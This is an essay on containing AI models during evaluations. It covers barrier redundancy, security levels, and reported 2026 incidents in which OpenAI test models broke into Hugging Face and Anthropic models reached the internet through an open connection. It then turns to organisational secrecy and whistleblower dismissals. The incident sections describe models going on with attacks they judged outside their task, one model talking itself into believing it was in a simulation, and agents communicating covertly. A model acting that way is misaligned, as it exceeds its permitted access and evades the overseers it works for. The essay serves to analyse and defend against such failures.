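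Somebody then has to check that the barriers work. The American biosafety manual, published by two government health agencies, tells high-containment laboratories to check theirs before they open and at least once a year afterwards. Once a year may be enough for walls and fans, but a software environment can change several times a week. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that security gaps often come from combinations of seemingly unrelated changes. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to verify their isolation before every evaluation, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

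Each barrier also needs an owner with both the duty and the money to maintain it. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. A research institute and a vaccine company shared a site there, and both worked with the virus. Government investigators concluded that it had probably escaped from a leaking drain. The waste water could still carry live virus because the final treatment took place at the far end of the drain. The institute, the company and the agriculture department had discussed replacing the old pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The department was involved in this dispute while also being the regulator that licensed the laboratories.

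Finally, the organisation needs to decide in advance which signs will halt the work, who can call the halt and what must be true before anyone restarts it. When a sign appears, it will probably be ambiguous, and the people who see it will have a reason to carry on.

### Three ways to grade containment

Microbiologists, RAND and Yudkowsky have each defined a series of containment levels. The biosafety levels in the table follow the American manual. RAND's levels concern the theft of model weights. Yudkowsky's levels are the operational security part of his *Six Dimensions*, and cover the code and other information that someone could use to rebuild an AGI.

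| Level | What it is meant to withstand |
|---|---|
| Biosafety 1 | Accidents with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill |
| Biosafety 2 | Accidents with microbes that cause moderate disease, mainly through cuts, splashes or swallowing |
| Biosafety 3 | Accidents with microbes that can kill people who breathe them in, such as tuberculosis |
| Biosafety 4 | Accidents with microbes that often kill and usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola |
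| RAND 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| RAND 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| RAND 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| RAND 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies |
| RAND 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Yudkowsky: token | Strangers wandering through the building |
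| Yudkowsky: improving | An amateur thief, such as somebody's little brother |
| Yudkowsky: adequate | Silent theft by a major government, unless it makes an unusual effort |
| Yudkowsky: excellent | No named attacker, but protection of military grade |

Biosafety levels are based on the harm the material would do to people exposed to it, whereas the other two scales are based on how capable the thief is. A high biosafety level therefore gives little protection against theft. Airlocks and filtered air could not have stopped a trusted scientist at Fort Detrick from carrying anthrax out, and laboratories have separate rules to prevent theft.

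RAND's second security level doesn't cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The third level requires two independent layers of security, the fourth requires four and the fifth eight. RAND warns that a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights if an attacker bribes an insider.

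The higher levels are also less certain. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, but some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drawn up with AI laboratories and government partners, covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. A developer that starts on these only when its models need level 5 will be years late.

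Yudkowsky's adequate rung falls near RAND's level 4. It requires screening like that for a government clearance, and a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Yudkowsky doubted that seeking military-grade protection would do more good than harm, since whoever provided it might not be fit to control the project. He observed that when two projects merge, the combined project is only as secure as the weaker one. Similarly, a developer that tests its models in a contractor's environment relies on the contractor's barriers to contain them, however well it guards its own buildings.

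None of the three ladders covers a hazard that looks for its own way out. A virus doesn't search for one, and RAND's attackers are people who want to steal the model. But RAND's third level assumes that an attacker may already be inside or may know of flaws nobody else has found. An evaluator could reasonably start from that level and treat the model as an inside attacker.

### What another barrier adds

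RAND's requirement that the layers be independent matters more than how many there are. Suppose each barrier fails once in 100 times. If three barriers fail independently, they will all fail together once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, defeats all three once in 1,000 times. For n barriers that each fail with probability p, and a shared cause with probability c,

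chance that everything fails = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With three barriers, the probability that everything fails is 0.001001, or about one in 1,000. The shared cause makes total failure about 1,000 times more likely than in the first calculation. Adding more barriers would hardly change the result. Even the third does little, because with two the probability is already about one in 900. If the team instead kept two barriers and made the shared cause ten times rarer, everything would fail only about once in 5,000 times.

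The difference is large when an organisation runs many tests. Over the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, a failure rate of one in a million would probably produce no escapes, while one in 1,000 would produce about 141. A shared cause would also tend to produce escapes in clusters. If someone misconfigures an environment, every run in it lacks the barrier until someone notices, so a month without trouble in one environment is very weak evidence that the next environment is secure.

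Nobody can measure c well in advance, because the shared causes that lead to failures are usually ones nobody listed. But a designer can at least ask, for each pair of barriers, what single event would disable both. Two firewalls from one supplier may have the same flaw, and a filter and an alarm may both depend on one person's account. At Pirbright, the two stages of treatment depended on one drain.

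### When redundancy does harm

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argues that an extra safeguard can make a system less safe. He explains why adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 2001, might reduce security.

One reason is that every addition can create a new way for the whole system to fail. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of metal that its designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. An extra guard may also be an insider. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one, a force of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of including at least one insider, and a force of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance.

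In an invented example, each barrier again fails once in 100 times, but each one also brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that defeats all the others. Two barriers would then fail together about three times in 10,000. A third would leave that rate almost unchanged and a fourth would raise it to about four in 10,000, so the organisation would gain no safety by paying for more than two.

Sagan's other two reasons are about how people behave. Social shirking can weaken a force of guards just as it weakens a panel of reviewers. Overcompensation happens when people who feel well protected take bigger risks. For example, an evaluation team might switch off more of a model's safeguards because it trusts the sandbox, while the engineers who maintain the sandbox rely on those same safeguards.

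Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple guard force and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation alone did not make them counterproductive. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not how often real guard forces behave this way. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, offers a little evidence from real sites. He worried that guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team, and interviews suggested that this had happened at some American plants after the regulator ordered tighter security.

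Bunn also points out, and Sagan accepts, that these arguments show only that an organisation should think carefully about how many guards to use. Extra guards may still be well worth having. For an AI evaluator, the lesson is to prefer a second barrier of a different kind to another copy of the first, and to remove barriers that nobody maintains.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability on a test called ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards switched off. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

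The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. When OpenAI published its findings, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company's people and systems had detected signs of trouble well before the break-in.

| Date | What came to notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders of incident response still didn't know what this meant in July |
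| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they needn't stop the run |
| 5 July | A shared service had collapsed, and staff found that someone or something had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaws it had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
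| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Staff investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the models' files | It contacted Hugging Face and realised that its own models were probably responsible |

OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. This was about eight weeks after the first sightings in May and nine days after the break-in began.

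OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, and used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the software wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI also hadn't removed tasks that might be impossible. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the incident. The rule against internet access and the rule against contact between separate runs both depended on one internal service that supplied software to the test machines, so a failure in that service could break both.

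OpenAI hasn't said who was responsible for each of these checks. It now promises clearer rules on which teams must respond to misbehaving models, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the rules were presumably unclear before. The team that saw the activity in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders who handled the collapse in July each knew part of what was happening, much like the people who knew something about Bruce Ivins. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of these signals. According to the New York Times report by Frenkel and colleagues, two employees had also warned executives about weak monitoring.

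The advice on 27 June looks worse now than it would have at the time, because a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking and most alerts about one will be false alarms. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff knew by then that something in the test environment had taken over an important service. They closed the routes they had found, which Yudkowsky would call ordinary paranoia, but the models were back on the internet the next day.

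Stopping the models also took longer than it should have. By 23 July staff had reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An organisation that had rehearsed a full shutdown would probably have had a complete list of the versions to stop.

### Anthropic's open door

The models in Anthropic's three incidents could reach the internet without breaking out, because the outside company that built the test environment had left its connection open by mistake. The instructions told the models that they had no connection, and nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed. The unchecked evaluation follows the same pattern.

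Anthropic shares responsibility with the outside company, whose configuration it trusted. It admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It calls the incidents a failure of operational security, yet later in the same post it says that its internal security posture didn't contribute to them. That is true if "internal" means Anthropic's own machines, but Anthropic decided to run its models in an environment it hadn't tested.

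Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, and that the company began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. This is a fair inference, since a review of samples would easily miss six runs among 141,006. If Anthropic had read a random 1 in 100 transcripts, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of picking any of the six.

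Anthropic was working on its security at the time. In April it began a large effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work. The engineers reduced the number of accounts with access to weights and customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. But Anthropic writes that this work missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. The engineers were focused on protecting what a thief would want, which didn't cover a model's actions in another company's test environment.

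In the incident AISI reported on 4 August, it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Isolation can't help when a test needs a connection, so the evaluator has to state what the model may access, watch it continuously and be able to cut it off.

Anthropic disclosed another gap in August that involved no break-in. It uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company was using the filters elsewhere, but for eleven months it evidently failed to check that they covered everyone they should.

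### The repairs, and who has checked them

OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment and is adding two separate layers of network isolation for risky work, so that one failure shouldn't be enough for a model to get out. It now requires its reasoning monitor to run whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, can use tools during training or evaluation. It is also building a way to halt every run of a given type at once, and is regularly using its own models to attack its environments.

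OpenAI's most important change may be a time limit for responding to its monitor's most severe alerts. The staff on call have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous enough to stop, whereas the new rule makes stopping the default. It will cause more pauses over false alarms, although most should be short. The rule still depends on someone responding to the alert, and in August OpenAI was working on a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody did.

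Anthropic built software that watches for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before a series of runs, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close supervision and without an internet connection. The evaluator should also confirm that each task has a solution, because models that can't solve a task often look for another way to complete it. During the runs, a monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should end any run that breaks them.

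Evaluators should also tell a model that it must not use the internet, rather than that it has no access. If somebody has left the connection open, a model that believes it has no access may conclude that any real company it encounters is part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet still applies in that case.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its main findings, but as a paid adviser. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in but not the sightings in May, the advice on 27 June or any of the repairs. Their analysis also focuses on the models' behaviour, whereas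 the worst organisational mistakes were about who knew what and who could stop the run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee have reviewed the repairs, but both are part of OpenAI.

At the end of August, Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR. The account of its repairs comes from Anthropic itself, as does the finding that its models had exploited various mistakes in its internal test environments without compromising anything outside them. Anthropic does report some unflattering facts, such as that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

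In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, IANS complains that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards and controls the whole industry should adopt. Without waiting for those, an outside auditor could ask OpenAI how many severe alerts it has had since August, how many led to a pause within 30 minutes, and when staff last practised stopping everything. She could also run that drill with a planted connection on a dummy server.

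### Basic security or a harder problem

Security practitioners have mostly blamed the 2026 incidents on a failure to take ordinary precautions. They have a strong case, since several of the failures could have been fixed without new science. Anthropic's contractor left a connection open, and nobody tested it. OpenAI gave many separate test runs the same login details for a shared service, left its monitor off, and restarted two days after discovering a takeover.

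Many AI safety researchers regard the incidents mainly as failures of alignment, since the models did things that nobody had asked for. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports that OpenAI similarly concluded that alignment failed as much as security did. Some of its models reasoned that attacking another company was probably outside their task, but carried on. They also used flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the break-in just by installing updates promptly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model recognised that its next step would be a real attack if the environment was real, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

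Each side has some interest in its own explanation. A developer may prefer people to believe that its model was astonishingly capable rather than that its staff dismissed an alarm. Security consultants make their living from ordinary precautions, and safety researchers have spent years predicting that models would behave like this.

People who see AI as a normal technology, one that society can govern by familiar means, take a position between the two. They agree that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but they don't think old security methods will be enough for models that keep improving. They would fund barriers and monitoring outside the model before spending more on its training. They would also make developers liable for what their models do and set standards for how these companies govern themselves. They are somewhat reassured that the models of 2026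 did limited damage and were bad at covering their tracks, which suggests that warnings will come before a catastrophe.

That is reassuring only if somebody reads the warnings and acts on them. Anthropic's transcripts contained clear evidence of break-ins long before anyone read them, and OpenAI's staff did look in June but let the run continue. Models may also get better at hiding what they do.

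The claim that known precautions would have worked at OpenAI rests partly on the company's own test. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the test shows that it can recognise behaviour the company already knew about. The test is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different. OpenAI had also already received one alert in June and another on 5 July, so a further alert in July might not have been enough.

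The two explanations are compatible, because harm requires both a model that tries something dangerous and barriers that let it succeed:

chance of harm in a run = chance that the model tries × chance that the barriers fail when it does

If a model tries to get past its barriers in one run out of 100, and the barriers fail once in 1,000 attempts, harm follows once in 100,000 runs. Making either rate ten times smaller has the same effect. The rate of attempts can change a great deal: OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. But both rates tend to rise as models become more capable and persistent, since a model that tries harder also finds more weaknesses.

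The two figures differ most in how well anyone can check them. An evaluator can attack an environment before a run and establish, for example, whether it has an open connection. Nobody has an equally reliable test for what a model will do when it meets a real temptation, as Anthropic discovered. A developer deciding what to repair first therefore has good reason to start with the barriers, even if it believes the deeper fault lies in the training.

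## Secrecy inside the organisation and its price

Some of what staff know about a model would help a thief or a hostile state, so organisations try to protect that information as well as the model itself. Under compartmentation, each person gets only the information their task requires. Members of a closed research group discuss their work freely with each other but with nobody outside. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that forbids employees to pass on secrets, usually even after they leave. Under pre-publication review, somebody checks a paper or talk for dangerous content before its author can release it.

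Compartments and closed groups work by limiting how many people know a secret. If each of n people has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently,

chance that somebody leaks it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula gives the chance that somebody notices a dangerous mistake in the secret work, if p is each person's chance of noticing. The table uses assumed chances of 1 in 1,000 that each person leaks the secret and 1 in 50 that each person notices the mistake.

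| People who know | Somebody leaks the secret | Somebody spots the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Telling 100 people instead of 10 makes a leak about ten times as likely, but it also makes it likely that someone will find any mistake. Whether to tell more people depends on whether a leak or an unnoticed mistake would do more harm. It also depends on who the extra people are. Those who handle a dangerous material every day are the most likely to see something wrong, but secrecy may exclude them because they are junior.

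### What the staff at Oak Ridge didn't know

Richard Feynman, who later served on the Challenger commission, worked during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In a 1975 talk, "Los Alamos from Below", he described visiting the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb. The senior people there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work. The workers under them didn't know what they were making, and the army wanted to keep it that way.

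Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, was checking the plant's measurements when he saw men wheeling a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way, and they saw no reason not to. The army had considered the danger and knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, and the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, which makes them much more likely to split uranium. By Feynman's account, a chain reaction in solution needs only about a hundredth as much uranium as a bomb. The solution wouldn't explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill everyone nearby. Modern figures are similar. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram can be enough in water.

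The men who worked with the tanks hadn't learned the physics needed to understand the danger, and the physicists who understood it hadn't seen the tanks. The officers between the two groups were relying on a number that was correct for dry metal.

Los Alamos worked out safe quantities and sent Feynman to explain them. The army hesitated to let him say why the limits existed. He replied that nobody could follow a set of rules safely without understanding them, and that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff there knew how the hazard worked. A colonel agreed after a few minutes' thought, and the engineers began to redesign the plant.

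Feynman's argument about rules is sound, even though he was telling a good story thirty years later with himself as its hero. Staff can obey a limit on how much uranium one room may hold and still miss the danger of a second batch on the other side of the wall. Someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls can see that danger for herself.

Lifting the secrecy wouldn't have been enough without the teaching. In 1999, workers at a civilian fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured about 16 kilograms of uranium in solution into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms, and two of them died. Their company had taught them little about why the limit mattered, although no military secrecy prevented it from doing so.

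The staff at Oak Ridge needed to know about slow neutrons, but not how to build a bomb. "Need to know" is therefore a reasonable rule, but it fails when the person applying it doesn't understand the hazard well enough to judge who needs which information. An AI developer could make the same mistake with the contractor in the unchecked evaluation by keeping the new model's abilities secret. The contractor would then build an environment suited to a weaker model.

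### MIRI's closed rooms

In 2018 Nate Soares announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a particular benefit to safety. The research aimed at what MIRI called deconfusion, which is learning to think about a subject such as optimisation without accidentally talking nonsense.

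Soares gave five reasons. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction. Outsiders would gain little from its half-formed thoughts, just as few scientists needed Michael Faraday's notebooks once James Clerk Maxwell had put the theory of electromagnetism into a few equations. Researchers would progress faster if they didn't have to write up their ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. They would also think more freely if they weren't worrying that an insight might help somebody build dangerous AI. Lastly, it was better to examine such worries, even silly ones, before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

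The fourth reason came from Soares noticing that he and other researchers flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, even though nobody can think through an idea's consequences before having it. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating process. People reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there.

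The worry was that nobody can predict where a basic insight will lead. Soares suggested that work on alignment might turn out to be like either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes a computer's answers more trustworthy without making the computer faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that can.

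A researcher who flinches from a harmless idea drops it before anyone can see that it is harmless. Checking ideas before publication, rather than before researchers explore them, should reduce these false alarms without letting more dangerous ideas out, provided the group keeps its secrets. This is a good argument for some privacy, but the evidence for it is weaker. It consists of reports from people who knew what the closed rooms were for, and who may have felt freer without having better ideas.

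Soares also listed the drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits. It would do less to speed up other people's research, get less feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and have more trouble raising money from donors who couldn't see its work. Keeping the research private would also take effort and cause social friction. MIRI would work to offset the harm to recruitment, and Soares wasn't much worried about the effect on other people's research, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full.

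Losing outside feedback looks like the most serious drawback of secrecy for research of this kind. People are often the last to notice their own confusion, which is why cryptographers want strangers to attack their schemes. Soares didn't think MIRI was giving up much, because people who read its papers usually misunderstood what they were for. Most readers may have, but one who understood could have saved MIRI years of work on a bad idea.

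### What became of the research

In 2018 Soares said that MIRI's aim was research, not outreach of any kind. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon of MIRI wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Bourgon announced a larger change in January 2024. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it gave priority to influencing policy and informing the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

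The failure of MIRI's research is almost no evidence that secrecy harmed it, because most research this ambitious fails anyway. Suppose that 90 per cent of such programmes fail if they publish everything, and that secrecy, if it does harm, raises the rate to 95 per cent. One failure then multiplies the odds that secrecy does harm by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. MIRI's change of direction in 2024 is also little evidence about the effect of secrecy, since MIRI attributed it to the speed of AI development and the difficulty of the problem.

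MIRI's experience is more informative about some of the drawbacks it had predicted. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave it about $7.7 million over two years, so secrecy didn't cut off its funding. But a large funder can ask questions in private, which an ordinary donor can't. Soares's list didn't include the loss to other researchers, who could spend years on the same failed ideas because MIRI kept most of the details to itself. Outsiders also can't judge whether the results were ever dangerous enough to need hiding. MIRI does deserve credit for saying publicly that the work had failed, which it could easily have avoided.

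### Jessica Taylor's account

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, when it was growing more secretive but Soares had not yet announced the formal policy. In a 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that MIRI had told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing something similar. She also wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion might make it come sooner.

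Taylor had a mental health crisis in 2017. She thought the secrecy had contributed, along with constant talk of catastrophe and of ideas too dangerous to share. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, replied that a social circle outside MIRI had contributed more than MIRI had. Taylor disputed this, and Alexander later qualified his claim. Other people who had worked at MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality (the CFAR of her title) differed in how much of her description they recognised.

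Nobody can determine from a forum thread what caused one person's illness, and the essay recalls events from four years earlier. The rule against asking is easier to assess. Weapons laboratories and some technology companies have similar rules, and many people work under them without harm. But an employee at a weapons laboratory can usually discuss her fears with a spouse or a doctor without giving away a design. At MIRI, as Taylor describes it, the frightening idea could itself be the secret, so someone who was afraid had few people to help her judge whether the fear was reasonable. Intelligence agencies partly address this problem by employing psychologists with security clearances. A small institute could at least name one or two trusted people outside the team whom staff may tell anything.

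### Telling a dissenter from a spy

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a dissenter from a spy, because both take information out of the organisation. Software that flags unusual downloads or messages to outsiders will flag an employee warning a regulator as readily as one selling designs to a competitor.

Suppose that in one year 50 employees of a developer take a safety concern outside and 5 take secrets to a rival. An investigator who catches one of these 55 people has about a 1 in 11 chance of having caught a thief. Then suppose the company names an outside recipient whom staff trust, and 45 of the 50 go there instead. Only ten people still use other routes, and half of them are thieves. An approved route for dissent therefore helps investigators as well as protecting dissenters. It works only if honest employees use it, and they won't if they expect the company to find out who spoke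 and punish them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works on a problem, and Wang was a co-author. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face.

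Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry, and its investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

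OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI also said on X that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". The company hasn't publicly identified the information it says they mishandled.

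All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first.

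Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 90 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of innocent researchers used it, finding it on a phone would multiply the odds of guilt by only 1.5. But a company that holds valuable secrets can reasonably insist that staff discuss its business on channels it can check later, because it can't use deleted messages to clear anyone either. If Korbak and Balesni knew of such a rule and ignored it, OpenAI had a genuine complaint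 even if they leaked nothing. The two sides dispute whether the rule was clear, among other things.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that if normal conduct could become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone at the company had to guess what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so in any case, and that its employees will judge it by whether safety advocacy damages anyone's career.

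OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, since a detailed explanation could reveal the secret it was protecting or expose it to a lawsuit. But it could still have given the researchers written reasons and let someone independent of the investigation examine the evidence. Without either, the dismissals discourage honest staff even if every one of them was justified, because the remaining staff can't tell which act to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute. OpenAI accused him of a leak, and he maintains that he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

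The dispute resembles the one at Oak Ridge because the secret and the hazard were partly the same thing. A design that hides a model's reasoning is valuable to competitors and makes the model harder to supervise. Anthropic set a clearer rule in October when it gave METR staff "employee-like access". It told its employees to share information with METR staff except in certain categories, including model architectures. A written rule means employees don't have to guess what they can share, but the exception for architectures would also cover the kind of design that worried Korbak and Balesni.

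### After the dismissals

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman what the three had shared and why it was a fireable offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked for a promise that OpenAI wouldn't dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them access to some of the same source code, training data and monitoring systems that its own researchers use. That is much more than evaluators usually get, but the terms for speaking to staff are much tighter. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be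 enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

Apollo's reports are subject to review before publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

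These terms are reasonable for an assessor testing a claim about a model, but poor for hearing from a frightened employee. Unless she is already on the list, the company will learn that she has come forward, which would probably be reason enough for someone who had watched the October dismissals to say nothing.

### What protects a reporter of danger in December 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo put shares worth nearly $2 million at risk by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

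The newer protections deal with part of that complaint.

| Protection | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies | Staff of that company | Safety concerns and breaches of its own rules | Managers or an internal hotline, and in OpenAI's case also government agencies |
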